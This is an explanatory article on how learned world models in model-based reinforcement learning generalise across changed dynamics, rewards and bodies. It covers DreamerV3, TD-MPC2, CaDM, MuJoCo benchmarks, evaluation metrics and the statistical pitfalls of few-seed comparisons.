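# Generalising learned world models across task scenarios in model-based reinforcement learning

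## World models, task scenarios and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a function that predicts the next state of its surroundings, and usually the reward, from the current state and action. The agent can then try actions inside the model, so it tends to need less real experience than an agent without one.

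A world model is usually useful only for the one robot and task that its training data came from. If a limb's mass, the target speed or the robot itself changes, the model may predict badly or be of little use. In this field, generalisation means keeping a single learned model useful across such changes. The word covers several different achievements, so more specific terms are needed to distinguish them.

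### The reinforcement learning problem

At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which for a simulated robot is a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. It picks an action $a_t$, for instance a torque for each motor, and receives a reward $r_t$, a single number that might measure forward speed. The environment then moves to a new state according to the dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state and action. The agent chooses its actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the possible states and actions, the dynamics, the reward function, the distribution of starting states and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

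The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives nearer rewards more weight. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, that is 20 steps, or two seconds. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state when the agent follows the policy, and many algorithms train a separate network to estimate it.

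Often the agent does not see the full state. For example, a single camera image shows where a leg is but not how fast it is moving. The agent instead receives an observation $o_t$, which an observation function produces from the state, and the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent then needs some memory of past observations and actions to infer what it cannot see.

### Fitting a world model and using it

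Researchers do not agree on what the term "world model" covers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. The broad sense includes general-purpose simulators that support causal reasoning. The narrow sense, common in model-based reinforcement learning, means a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Work on simulated robots mostly uses the narrow sense.

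The standard way to fit the transition function is maximum likelihood. The agent records transitions $(s, a, s')$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network $\hat{p}_\theta$ until the recorded next states are as probable as possible under the model:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \log \hat{p}_\theta(s'|s,a)$$

If the network outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, this amounts to minimising the squared error of the guess. The sum includes only recorded transitions, so the data constrain the model only in the states and scenarios the agent has encountered. Elsewhere, the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates.

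Once it has a model, the agent can chain predictions into a rollout by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. It can turn rollouts into behaviour in two main ways.

An agent can use a learned world model to plan at each step. It samples many candidate action sequences, rolls each out in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples again near the sequences that scored best. After a few rounds, it executes only the first action of the best plan, observes the resulting state and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

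The other is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. The agent starts from states it has already visited, runs its current policy inside the model for some steps, and uses the imagined results to improve the policy. The trained policy then produces actions directly, without search. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, combined imagined experience with real experience, and many later algorithms follow its design.

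Murphy notes that planning at every step can be slow, but that it tailors the action to the current state and does not depend on how well a previously learned policy generalises. In a new scenario, a planner that has the right reward function and looks far enough ahead needs only good predictions, whereas a policy trained in imagination is a second learned component that can fail even where the model still predicts well. Some algorithms neither plan nor train a policy in imagination. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MR.Q trains a predictive model only to shape its internal representation and never uses rollouts to choose actions.

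### DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2

Two architectures recur throughout this literature, and they differ in what the model has to predict.

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, learns by reconstructing its observations. Its latent state, the internal vector in which it makes predictions, has two parts. A recurrent part $h_t$ carries memory forward, and a random part $z_t$ holds what is new at each step:

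$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The encoder $q$ uses the actual observation to infer $z_t$. The predictor $p$ estimates $z_t$ from the memory $h_t$ alone, so the model can generate rollouts without observations. Other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

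Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The prediction loss penalises errors in the reconstructed observation, the reward and the end-of-episode signal. The dynamics loss pulls the predictor's output towards the encoder's. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, pulls the encoder towards outputs that are easier to predict. Too strong a pull on the encoder would make the latent state trivial to predict but leave it with almost no information. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch off the dynamics and representation losses whenever they fall below a small threshold, so that training minimises only the prediction loss.

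DreamerV3 trains an actor network to pick actions and a critic network to estimate returns, both on imagined 16-step rollouts in the latent space. The discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 330 steps, so the critic has to estimate the return beyond the sixteenth step. In the environment, the agent samples actions from the actor without planning.

TD-MPC2 has no decoder and never reconstructs an observation. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. Their model has five parts:

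- an encoder, $z = h(s, e)$, which turns the state into a latent state
- latent dynamics, $z' = d(z, a, e)$, which predict the next latent state
- a reward predictor, $\hat{r} = R(z, a, e)$
- a value predictor, $\hat{q} = Q(z, a, e)$, which estimates the return from this point on
- a policy prior, $\hat{a} = p(z, e)$, which suggests promising actions

The extra input $e$ is a task embedding, a vector that identifies the current task to the networks. An agent trained on a single task does not use it.

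The loss again has three terms, which penalise errors in the predicted latent state, reward and value. The target for the latent state is the encoder's output for the state that actually followed. This target is held fixed, so training moves the prediction towards it and not the reverse. The value target is the observed reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next step, as in temporal-difference learning (the "TD" in the name). The reward and value terms train the latent state to represent what matters for control.

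TD-MPC2 plans at every step. It scores a candidate action sequence of length $H$ by the rewards the model predicts, plus a value estimate for everything after the last step:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

Without the last term, the planner would ignore every consequence more than $H$ steps away. Some candidates come from the policy prior, and each search starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step.

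A table in Murphy's overview shows that what a model predicts and how the agent uses it are separate choices. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, reconstructs observations but plans at each step, while a variant called DreamingV2 drops reconstruction but still trains its policy in imagination. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 differ in at least these two choices, so a difference in their scores on a new scenario does not by itself show which one was responsible. Murphy notes that observations may contain details irrelevant to the task, and that the way observations arise may shift between training and testing. Either can hurt a model that has to reconstruct its observations in full. A latent-only model avoids reconstruction, but its latent state is shaped by the rewards and values of the tasks in its training data.

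### Scenarios and contexts

A scenario is one complete decision problem. Xiong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *MrCoM*, specify it by a tuple, that is, a fixed list of parts, of which there are eight:

$$(T, \; r, \; \mathcal{S}, \; \mathcal{A}, \; \Omega, \; \mathcal{O}, \; \rho_0, \; \gamma)$$

$T$ is the dynamics (the $p(s'|s,a)$ above) and $r$ is the reward function. $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of possible states and actions, and the observation function $\Omega$ maps a state to an observation in the set $\mathcal{O}$. $\rho_0$ is the starting distribution and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Much of the literature calls a scenario defined this way a "task". Two scenarios can differ in any of these parts, but five matter most for a shared world model.

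- **Dynamics.** The robot has a longer torso, or the floor is more slippery.
- **Reward.** The same robot on the same floor should now run at half speed.
- **State space.** A different body has different joints, and so a different list of numbers describes it.
- **Action space.** In the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, the humanoid takes 21 numbers per action and the dog 38.
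- **Observation function.** The body and the physics stay the same, but a sensor becomes noisy or drops out.

Real applications combine changes in dynamics, observations and reward. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car. The road surface changes the dynamics, the weather and light change the observations, and the destination changes the reward.

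The simplest formal treatment gathers everything that distinguishes one scenario from another into a single quantity, the context $c$. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, proposed the idea for problems whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden parameter that does not change over time. Their example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device, and they assumed a small, known number of contexts. For robots the context is more often continuous, such as a mass or a length. The dynamics become

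$$p_c(s'|s,a)$$

so that the same action in the same state can have different results under different contexts. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to state the goal of generalisation. Training scenarios have contexts drawn from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}(c)$, test scenarios have unseen contexts drawn from $p_{\text{test}}(c)$, and the model should predict accurately in the test scenarios too.

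In Kirk and colleagues' formal version, the context may change between episodes but never within one, and the agent may or may not be able to observe it. When it cannot, the whole collection of scenarios amounts to one large POMDP whose hidden state includes the context, so methods built for partial observability, such as DreamerV3's recurrent memory, are natural candidates. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same set-up. Gravity or friction varies from episode to episode, the reward function stays fixed, and the agent has to infer the context from recent experience. Learning theorists use "context" differently when they study "contextual decision processes", where, as in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), it means what the agent observes at each step.

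A test is in-distribution if $p_{\text{test}}$ covers the same range as $p_{\text{train}}$, and out-of-distribution if the test contexts come from outside that range. Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated video games, is in-distribution because the agent trains on 200 levels drawn at random from the full set and is then tested on the full set. A controller that trains in simulation and then runs on a real robot faces an out-of-distribution test.

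The formalism does not guarantee that learning on some contexts helps with others. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct collections of scenarios in which generalisation is impossible without strong prior knowledge of the new contexts. Every method therefore relies on some assumption about what the scenarios share, whether or not its designers state it. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that scenarios with similar contexts behave similarly. This is reasonable when a robot's leg is slightly heavier, but much less obviously so for a different robot.

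Generalisation can be measured by whether the model's predictions stay accurate in the new scenario, or by whether an agent that uses the model still earns a high return there. Kirk and colleagues use returns, and define the generalisation gap as the policy's average return over the training contexts minus its average over the test contexts. They recommend it only as a supplement to the test return, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

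### How much varies in each setting

Systems described as generalising may differ widely in what they allow to vary. Xiong and colleagues compare four settings. DreamerV3 builds a world model for one task at a time. CaDM, Lee and colleagues' context-aware dynamics model, infers changed dynamics from the last few steps. *MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) adapts DreamerV3 to families of scenarios that share state and action spaces but differ in dynamics and reward. MrCoM, Xiong and colleagues' own system, trains one latent model on data from several robots, in a setting they call a Meta-POMDP.

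| Setting | Dynamics | Reward | State space | Action space | Observation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| CaDM | varies | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| MAMBA | varies | varies | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| MrCoM's Meta-POMDP | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies |

The DreamerV3 row describes the problem the system was built for, but the network isn't limited to that problem. MAMBA is a modified DreamerV3, and Xiong and colleagues use DreamerV3 as a baseline in their multi-scenario tests. Lee and colleagues make CaDM's problem easier by giving the planner the true reward function, so the model has to learn only the dynamics. The last row goes beyond the contextual MDP as Kirk and colleagues define it, because their definition fixes the action space. The table uses "varies" for changes of any size, so a torso 5% longer and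 a torso twice as long would get the same entry.

### Three different claims

Papers on world models make three claims that readers, and sometimes authors, run together.

**The same hyperparameters work on many tasks.** Hyperparameters are the settings a person chooses before training, such as network sizes and loss weights. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with one configuration, and Hansen and colleagues did the same for TD-MPC2 on 104. This is useful in practice because tuning takes a lot of time and compute, and reinforcement learning is notoriously sensitive to these settings. But each task had its own training run and ended with its own weights. Only the configuration carried over between tasks, and no trained model was used in a scenario other than its own.

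*Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of DreamerV3-style models for drone navigation, examines both the training recipe and the trained model. It finds that the quality of a world model depends far more on architecture and training choices than on the environment that supplied the data, and concludes that one configuration will do for all its environments. That finding concerns hyperparameters, and only the study's cross-test bears on whether a trained model transfers. This test takes the model trained in each environment and runs it in the others, first with real observations to guide it and then, after one second, on imagination alone.

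In multitask training, a single network learns from pooled data and has to perform every task in the pool. Hansen and colleagues trained one TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks that spanned different bodies and action spaces. Newt, which builds on TD-MPC2, takes language instructions and covers hundreds of tasks with one world model. The natural baseline is a specialist model trained on one scenario alone. If the shared model matches the specialists, it has at least avoided interference between tasks, and if it beats them, training on the other tasks has helped. In both cases, the model had training data from every task on which it is scored.

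**One set of weights serves unseen tasks.** This is generalisation in the sense of $p_{\text{test}}(c)$, and neither of the other claims implies it. TD-MPC2 shows why, because it learns one embedding for each task in the training pool and has none for a new task. Hansen and colleagues initialise the new embedding from that of a similar task or from a random vector, and then train further. A model that infers its context from recent experience, as CaDM does, doesn't need a learned embedding for each task, and in principle neither does one that takes instructions in words. Experiments must then test whether their outputs are good in an unseen context. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but still lists multi-task transfer as an open problem.

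A single experiment can support different claims for different parts of the tuple. Xiong and colleagues train MrCoM on pooled data from three simulated robots, a hopper, a walker and a cheetah, and then test it on the same three with new body sizes and target speeds. These changes can give the model dynamics and rewards it has not seen, but not new state and action spaces, because all three bodies were in the training data. The table therefore lists state and action spaces as varying for MrCoM only in the sense that one model handles several known bodies, and the experiment does not test it on a fourth.

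### Zero-shot use and use after further training

Results on an unseen scenario depend heavily on when performance is measured. A zero-shot result is measured before any training on the new scenario. Kirk and colleagues give two reasons to care about zero-shot results. First, an agent that will keep learning after deployment must already perform reasonably well at the start to be safe to deploy. Second, if a model has to pass an expensive audit, each later update may require repeating the audit.

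A zero-shot agent can still adapt at test time. CaDM keeps its weights fixed but updates its estimate of the context as new transitions come in, which changes its predictions. MAMBA's agent plays several episodes in a row in the same scenario, typically using the first to explore and the later ones to exploit what it has found. Its weights don't change either, so the result is zero-shot in the sense of "no further training". Kirk and colleagues are stricter, scoring the policy within a single episode and allowing no earlier data from the test scenario.

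Other work continues training an existing model. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) takes TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and adapts them to 10 new ones at once. It tests whether the old model speeds up learning on the new tasks and whether the agent can still perform the original 70. For each target scenario, MrCoM's published procedure collects new data, trains a policy on a mixture of real and imagined transitions, and updates the world model.

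When an agent trains further on a new scenario, a high final return is weak evidence that its earlier training helped, because almost any competent algorithm will do well there after enough new data. A more informative test compares the agent with one that starts from random weights and receives the same amount of new data.

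## How generalisation is tested on simulated robots

Most tests of generalisation use simulated robots, because a researcher can change a simulated leg's mass by editing one number. The usual simulator is MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that Todorov, Erez and Tassa introduced in 2012.

### What MuJoCo computes

A MuJoCo robot consists of rigid links, the joints that connect them and the motors that drive the joints. At each step the simulator takes the joint positions $q$, the joint velocities $v$ and the motor commands, works out which bodies are touching, and solves for the accelerations $\dot{v}$ in

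$$M(q)\,\dot{v} + c(q,v) = \tau + J(q)^\top f$$

The matrix $M$ describes how strongly the links' masses resist acceleration. The term $c$ collects gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, and $\tau$ contains the motor torques and the damping in the joints. $J^\top$ converts the contact forces $f$ into torques at the joints. MuJoCo then advances the positions and velocities by a few milliseconds and repeats the calculation.

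An environment usually holds each action for several of the simulator's time steps. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, holds it for five steps of 0.01 seconds, so the "next state" a world model must predict is 0.05 seconds ahead.

The parameters that researchers vary affect different terms of the equation. A heavier link changes $M$ and the gravity part of $c$, stronger damping changes $\tau$, and the friction coefficient limits the sideways part of $f$.

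### The standard bodies and their rewards

Gym, OpenAI's library of environments, made a handful of MuJoCo bodies standard. In the table, $\dot{x}$ is forward speed and $\|a\|^2$ is the sum of the squared motor commands. The HalfCheetah, Ant and SlimHumanoid rows describe the versions that Lee and colleagues used to test CaDM, and the other two rows describe Gym's own versions.

| Body | Build | Numbers per observation | Numbers per action | Reward per step |
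|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | two legs, moves in a vertical plane | 20 | 6 | $\dot{x} - 0.05\|a\|^2$ |
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a vertical plane | 11 | 3 | $\dot{x} + 1 - 0.001\|a\|^2$ |
| Walker2d | two legs, moves in a vertical plane | 17 | 6 | $\dot{x} + 1 - 0.001\|a\|^2$ |
| Ant | four legs, moves in three dimensions | 41 | 8 | $\dot{x} + 0.05 - 0.005\|a\|^2$ |
| SlimHumanoid | two arms and two legs, moves in three dimensions | 45 | 17 | $\tfrac{50}{3}\dot{x} - 0.1\|a\|^2$, plus 5 while the torso is 1 to 2 metres high |

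The observations consist mainly of joint angles and velocities. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah episodes always run for the full 1,000 steps. SlimHumanoid is a version of Gym's Humanoid, whose observations each contain several hundred numbers.

Returns on these tasks have no fixed maximum and are hard to interpret without the reward formula. A HalfCheetah return of 5,000 corresponds to an average speed of roughly five metres per second. A SlimHumanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps collects more than 4,700, so an agent that scores 1,500 has probably spent most of the episode on the ground. Papers also use different versions of the same task, so their scores may not be comparable. Gym's own HalfCheetah, for example, has 17 numbers per observation and twice the control penalty of Lee and colleagues' version.

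*DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a second family of MuJoCo tasks, with equivalents of all the Gym domains and many more. According to *dm_control* (2020), nearly all its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000 and can reasonably be averaged over tasks. A score of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but one below 800 is certainly suboptimal. The designers intended the domains to stay unmodified so that published scores would remain comparable. Testing generalisation requires modifying them, and therefore running new baselines.

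### Changing the body: the moderate and extreme protocol

Lee and colleagues' test of CaDM set a pattern that later papers followed. For HalfCheetah, it goes like this:

1. At the start of each training episode, draw a mass factor and a damping factor from the list 0.75, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.25. The first multiplies the mass of every link and the second the damping of every joint. The agent sees neither number.
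2. Collect ten episodes with the planner and train the model on the data. Do this 20 times.
3. Keep the version of the model that had the highest average return during training.
4. Without further training, run it in "moderate" scenarios, with factors of 0.40, 0.50, 1.50 or 1.60, and in "extreme" ones, with factors of 0.20, 0.30, 1.70 or 1.80.
5. Repeat the whole procedure five times and report the mean and standard deviation of the returns.

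Pendulum, where a motor swings a rod upright, varies the rod's mass and length. Ant multiplies the mass of two legs by a factor and divides the mass of the other two by the same factor. CrippledHalfCheetah disables one randomly chosen motor to imitate a broken joint.

The protocol tests only extrapolation, because every test value lies outside the training range. Without tests on unseen values inside the range, such as 0.95, a reader cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from the distance to the training range or would appear with any new value.

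Because the planner has the true reward function, mistakes in a learned reward cannot contribute to the drop.

Step 3 uses no test data, so it does not leak information about the test scenarios. However, only the training score is the best of 20, which may account for part of the drop from training to test. Choices like this can change how methods rank. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated DER, an Atari game-playing agent, using the protocol from its rival CURL, in which the reported score is the maximum over evaluations. DER then scored far above CURL's published results, although CURL had seemed the better method.

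The moderate and extreme columns in the published ranges for Ant are probably swapped. Training uses factors from 0.85 to 1.0, the moderate test 0.20 to 0.40, and the extreme test 0.40 to 0.60. The extreme range is closer to training, yet every method scored lower in the extreme test.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of protocol with their own parameter lists. Guo, Gong and Tao (2022), in *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reused Lee and colleagues' lists. Both papers kept the assumption that the reward is known.

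### What to measure

One-step error is the most direct measure of a world model. It is usually the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state, averaged over test transitions. Its size depends on the units and on how the state is written down, so *Before We Adapt* (2026) divides the error in a new context, $E_c$, by the average error in the training context:

$$\text{gap}_c = \log_{10}\left(E_c / \overline{E}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

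A gap of 0 means the error does not increase in the new scenario, and a gap of 1 means it is ten times as large. The paper trained models in one room of a simple four-room world and tested them in the others. The gap depended strongly on how the observations represented the agent's position. Global coordinates change from room to room even where movement works the same way, which may explain part of the error. One weakness of using a ratio is that a model with a tiny training error can have a large gap and still predict the new scenario better than other models.

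Multi-step error measures prediction accuracy over a whole rollout. *WestWorld* (2026), a world model for many kinds of robot, receives 50 steps of history and predicts the next 100. This is closer to how agents use a model, since a planner such as CaDM's predicts 30 steps ahead. But the test uses recorded actions, and a planner may try quite different ones.

Return measures what the agent achieves, so it includes the effects of the planner or policy as well as the model. Raw return also mixes the agent's skill with the difficulty of the scenario, because a robot with very heavy legs will be slow under any controller. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, correct for this by rescaling the agent's return in each context $c$ between two reference points:

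$$\text{score}_c = \frac{G_c^{\text{agent}} - G_c^{\text{random}}}{G_c^{\text{expert}} - G_c^{\text{random}}}$$

Each agent's return is scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert, which is an agent trained in that context, scores 1. Suppose an agent earns 800 with a normal body and 450 with a heavy one, while experts earn 900 and 500 and a random policy earns 100 with either. The agent's return is nearly halved with the heavy body, but its score is 0.875 in both cases. Training an expert for every context takes a lot of computation, so Prasanna and colleagues trained experts for selected contexts and used the nearest one as the reference.

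Two kinds of gap appear in the literature. Kirk and colleagues' generalisation gap compares training contexts with test contexts. The optimality gap, which Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, define, compares the agent with the best possible policy in each context and averages the shortfall:

$$\mathcal{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\right]$$

The optimal return $G_{c,\pi^*}$ is usually unknown, so researchers use a specialist's return instead. If the specialist trained badly, the measured gap is smaller than the true gap.

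If training continues on the new scenario, researchers can also count the steps an agent needs to reach a chosen return, or compare learning curves. *WestWorld* compares learning curves for prediction with and without pretraining, using data from three real robots.

### Lower error, lower return

A model with lower prediction error can still lead to a lower return. Suppose a robot can choose between two actions, and its reward is its speed after one step. The true speed is 1.0 after action A and 1.2 after action B.

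| | Predicted speed, A | Predicted speed, B | Mean squared error | Action chosen | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.0144 | A | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.25 | B | 1.2 |

Model 1's squared error is about 17 times smaller than Model 2's, but it ranks the actions in the wrong order. Model 2 greatly overestimates the value of both actions, but this does no harm because it ranks them correctly and the planner uses only the ranking.

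In experiments, too, lower prediction error does not always come with better control. When Guo and colleagues removed one component of their method on Pendulum, the prediction error fell, but so did the return in unseen scenarios. They suspect that the reduced model had overfitted to the training scenarios. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) examined individual plans in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong distribution shifts. Reporting only prediction error therefore does not establish whether a model is better for control.

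### What to compare with

A high score on an unseen body does not show that a method generalises, because a simpler agent may do as well. Four comparisons help to locate the source of a good result:

- a specialist trained on the test scenario, which shows how much return was available there
- a pooled model that trains on the same varied scenarios but has no special mechanism for context
- a model that receives the true context as an input, which shows what better inference of the context might gain
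- a model-free agent, which learns a policy without a world model and shows whether the world model was needed at all

An agent trained on many scenarios can perform worse than specialists trained on one scenario each, even on scenarios it has seen. Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent on 64 versions of CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with different pole lengths, and one specialist on each version. When tested on the same pole lengths, the shared agent finished about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists.

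Prasanna and colleagues' results show why the pooled baseline matters. They varied gravity and motor strength on the Control Suite's walker and gave the agents state features instead of images. The normalised scores were:

| DreamerV3 variant | Both parameters inside the training range | Both outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the default body only | 0.842 | 0.520 |
| Pooled, context hidden | 0.966 | 0.764 |
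| Context added to the observation | 0.972 | 0.727 |
| Context built into the world model | 0.982 | 0.677 |

Outside the training range, varied training data accounted for all of the improvement over the default agent, and giving the agent the true context added nothing further. This is one of several settings, and the variant with context built in did best when Prasanna and colleagues combined the results from all of them. But in this setting, comparing only the default agent with a context-aware agent trained on varied data would have made the gain from the data look like an effect of the context mechanism.

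The third column also shows that a model given the true context can score lower than one without it. The raw value of gravity may be a poor guide when it lies outside the training range. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* reports a similar case in Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. In the extrapolation test with state features, its best variant, which infers the context, scored 0.372, while two models given the true values scored 0.227 and 0.278.

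Comparisons with model-free agents need to account for the amount of training data. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on SlimHumanoid, an ordinary model-free agent scored about 3,760 in the moderate range, roughly three times the best planner's score. However, it had trained for five million steps, while the planners had trained for at most 200,000.

### Why five seeds settle little

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial network weights. Runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different returns. On SlimHumanoid in the moderate range, Lee and colleagues report a mean return over five runs of 1,004 (standard deviation 798) for a plain dynamics model and 1,229 (standard deviation 374) for the same model with CaDM's context encoder.

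The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. As *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains, a confidence interval answers a different question, namely how well the runs pin down the mean. For a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over $n$ runs, the usual approximation is

$$95\%\ \text{CI} \approx \mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives roughly 305 to 1,704 for the plain model and 901 to 1,557 with CaDM. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. The true uncertainty is larger, because five runs also give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. The standard correction for this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. Five runs can establish a very large difference, such as the rise from about 2,020 to 7,090 on HalfCheetah when CaDM was added to an ensemble of models, but many claimed improvements are much smaller.

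Agarwal and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning papers commonly used three to ten runs per task and often compared averages without confidence intervals. They recommend a stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program draws runs at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the task originally had. It then computes the overall score, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Pooling tasks gave good intervals with about ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

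They suggest the interquartile mean for the overall score, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. A few outlier runs can't dominate it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. They also propose the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another, by any margin, on a randomly chosen task.

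Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on six Control Suite tasks and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. They concluded that many of the claimed improvements were spurious.

Researchers usually test the same trained agent in every context, so a lucky random seed raises many of its scores together. A bootstrap that treats those scores as independent produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. Unequal numbers of runs also make comparisons less reliable. Guo and colleagues, for example, ran their own method ten times and the baselines three times, which leaves the baselines' averages much less certain.

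### CARL and the benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026

CARL, a benchmark library described by Benjamins and colleagues, turns existing environments into families with adjustable contexts. It covers classic control problems, part of the Control Suite, walking robots in the Brax physics engine, and a few non-robotic tasks. Of its 145 context features, which include gravity, friction, mass and damping, 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. It is therefore much better suited to testing generalisation to changed physics than to changed goals. Researchers specify the exact distributions of contexts for training and testing, and decide whether the agent sees the context.

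This control lets researchers find out which changes matter. Benjamins and colleagues trained a model-free agent on the default Pendulum and then varied one feature at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value. Changing the starting angle or velocity made almost no difference, while changing gravity or rod length caused many failures. Some extreme settings may be impossible for any agent, which is another reason to compare with a specialist. *CARL* (2021), which presented the first version of the library, had already reported that agents coped with new contexts inside the training distribution and failed outside it.

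Prasanna and colleagues used CARL to separate three cases that the moderate and extreme protocol does not distinguish: all parameters inside the training range, all outside it, or one inside and one outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* adopted this design in 2025, with ten seeds and bootstrap intervals. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 metres per second squared in training, and the extrapolation tests went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6. The walker's motor strength ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 times normal in the test. The best extrapolation scores differed widely between tasks, at about 0.78 on the walker and 0.37 on Ball-in-Cup, which a single average would obscure.

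Recent papers still use the older MuJoCo bodies. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) tests model-free policies on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, and varies mass, damping, friction and motor torque together. It describes each scenario with 8 to 36 numbers, depending on the body, whereas CaDM used two for HalfCheetah. MrCoM is also tested on three of the older bodies. Other tests train one agent on a pool of tasks. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares such an agent with 18 specialists on the Control Suite, and MMBench extends the pool to 200 tasks.

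Newer benchmarks also vary appearance and goals. Maes and colleagues' platform can change colours, shapes and physical properties in many environments, including MuJoCo's. In their Push-T test, changing only the background colour cut the success rate of two world models from 50.8% to 6%. *AnyGoal* (2026) keeps the environment the same and changes the goal. A model trained on Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T, a variant that requires only simple two-dimensional navigation, even though its training data included each of the states and actions separately.

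## Why a model fails when the dynamics change

A cart on a level, frictionless track is enough to show how a change in the dynamics can defeat a world model. A motor pushes the cart with a force $F$, and over a time step $\Delta t$ the cart's speed changes according to its mass $m$:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}$$

The state is the cart's position and speed, the action is the force, and the mass is the context. With a force of 1 newton and steps of 0.1 seconds, a 1-kilogram cart gains 0.10 metres per second at each step, and a 2-kilogram cart gains 0.05. A model trained only on the lighter cart can fit its data perfectly and still predict a gain of 0.10 for the heavier one, twice the true gain.

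Failures of this kind have four causes. The model's input leaves out the cart's mass, training on pooled data makes the model average over carts that behave differently, errors build up over a rollout, and planning favours actions whose value the model overestimates.

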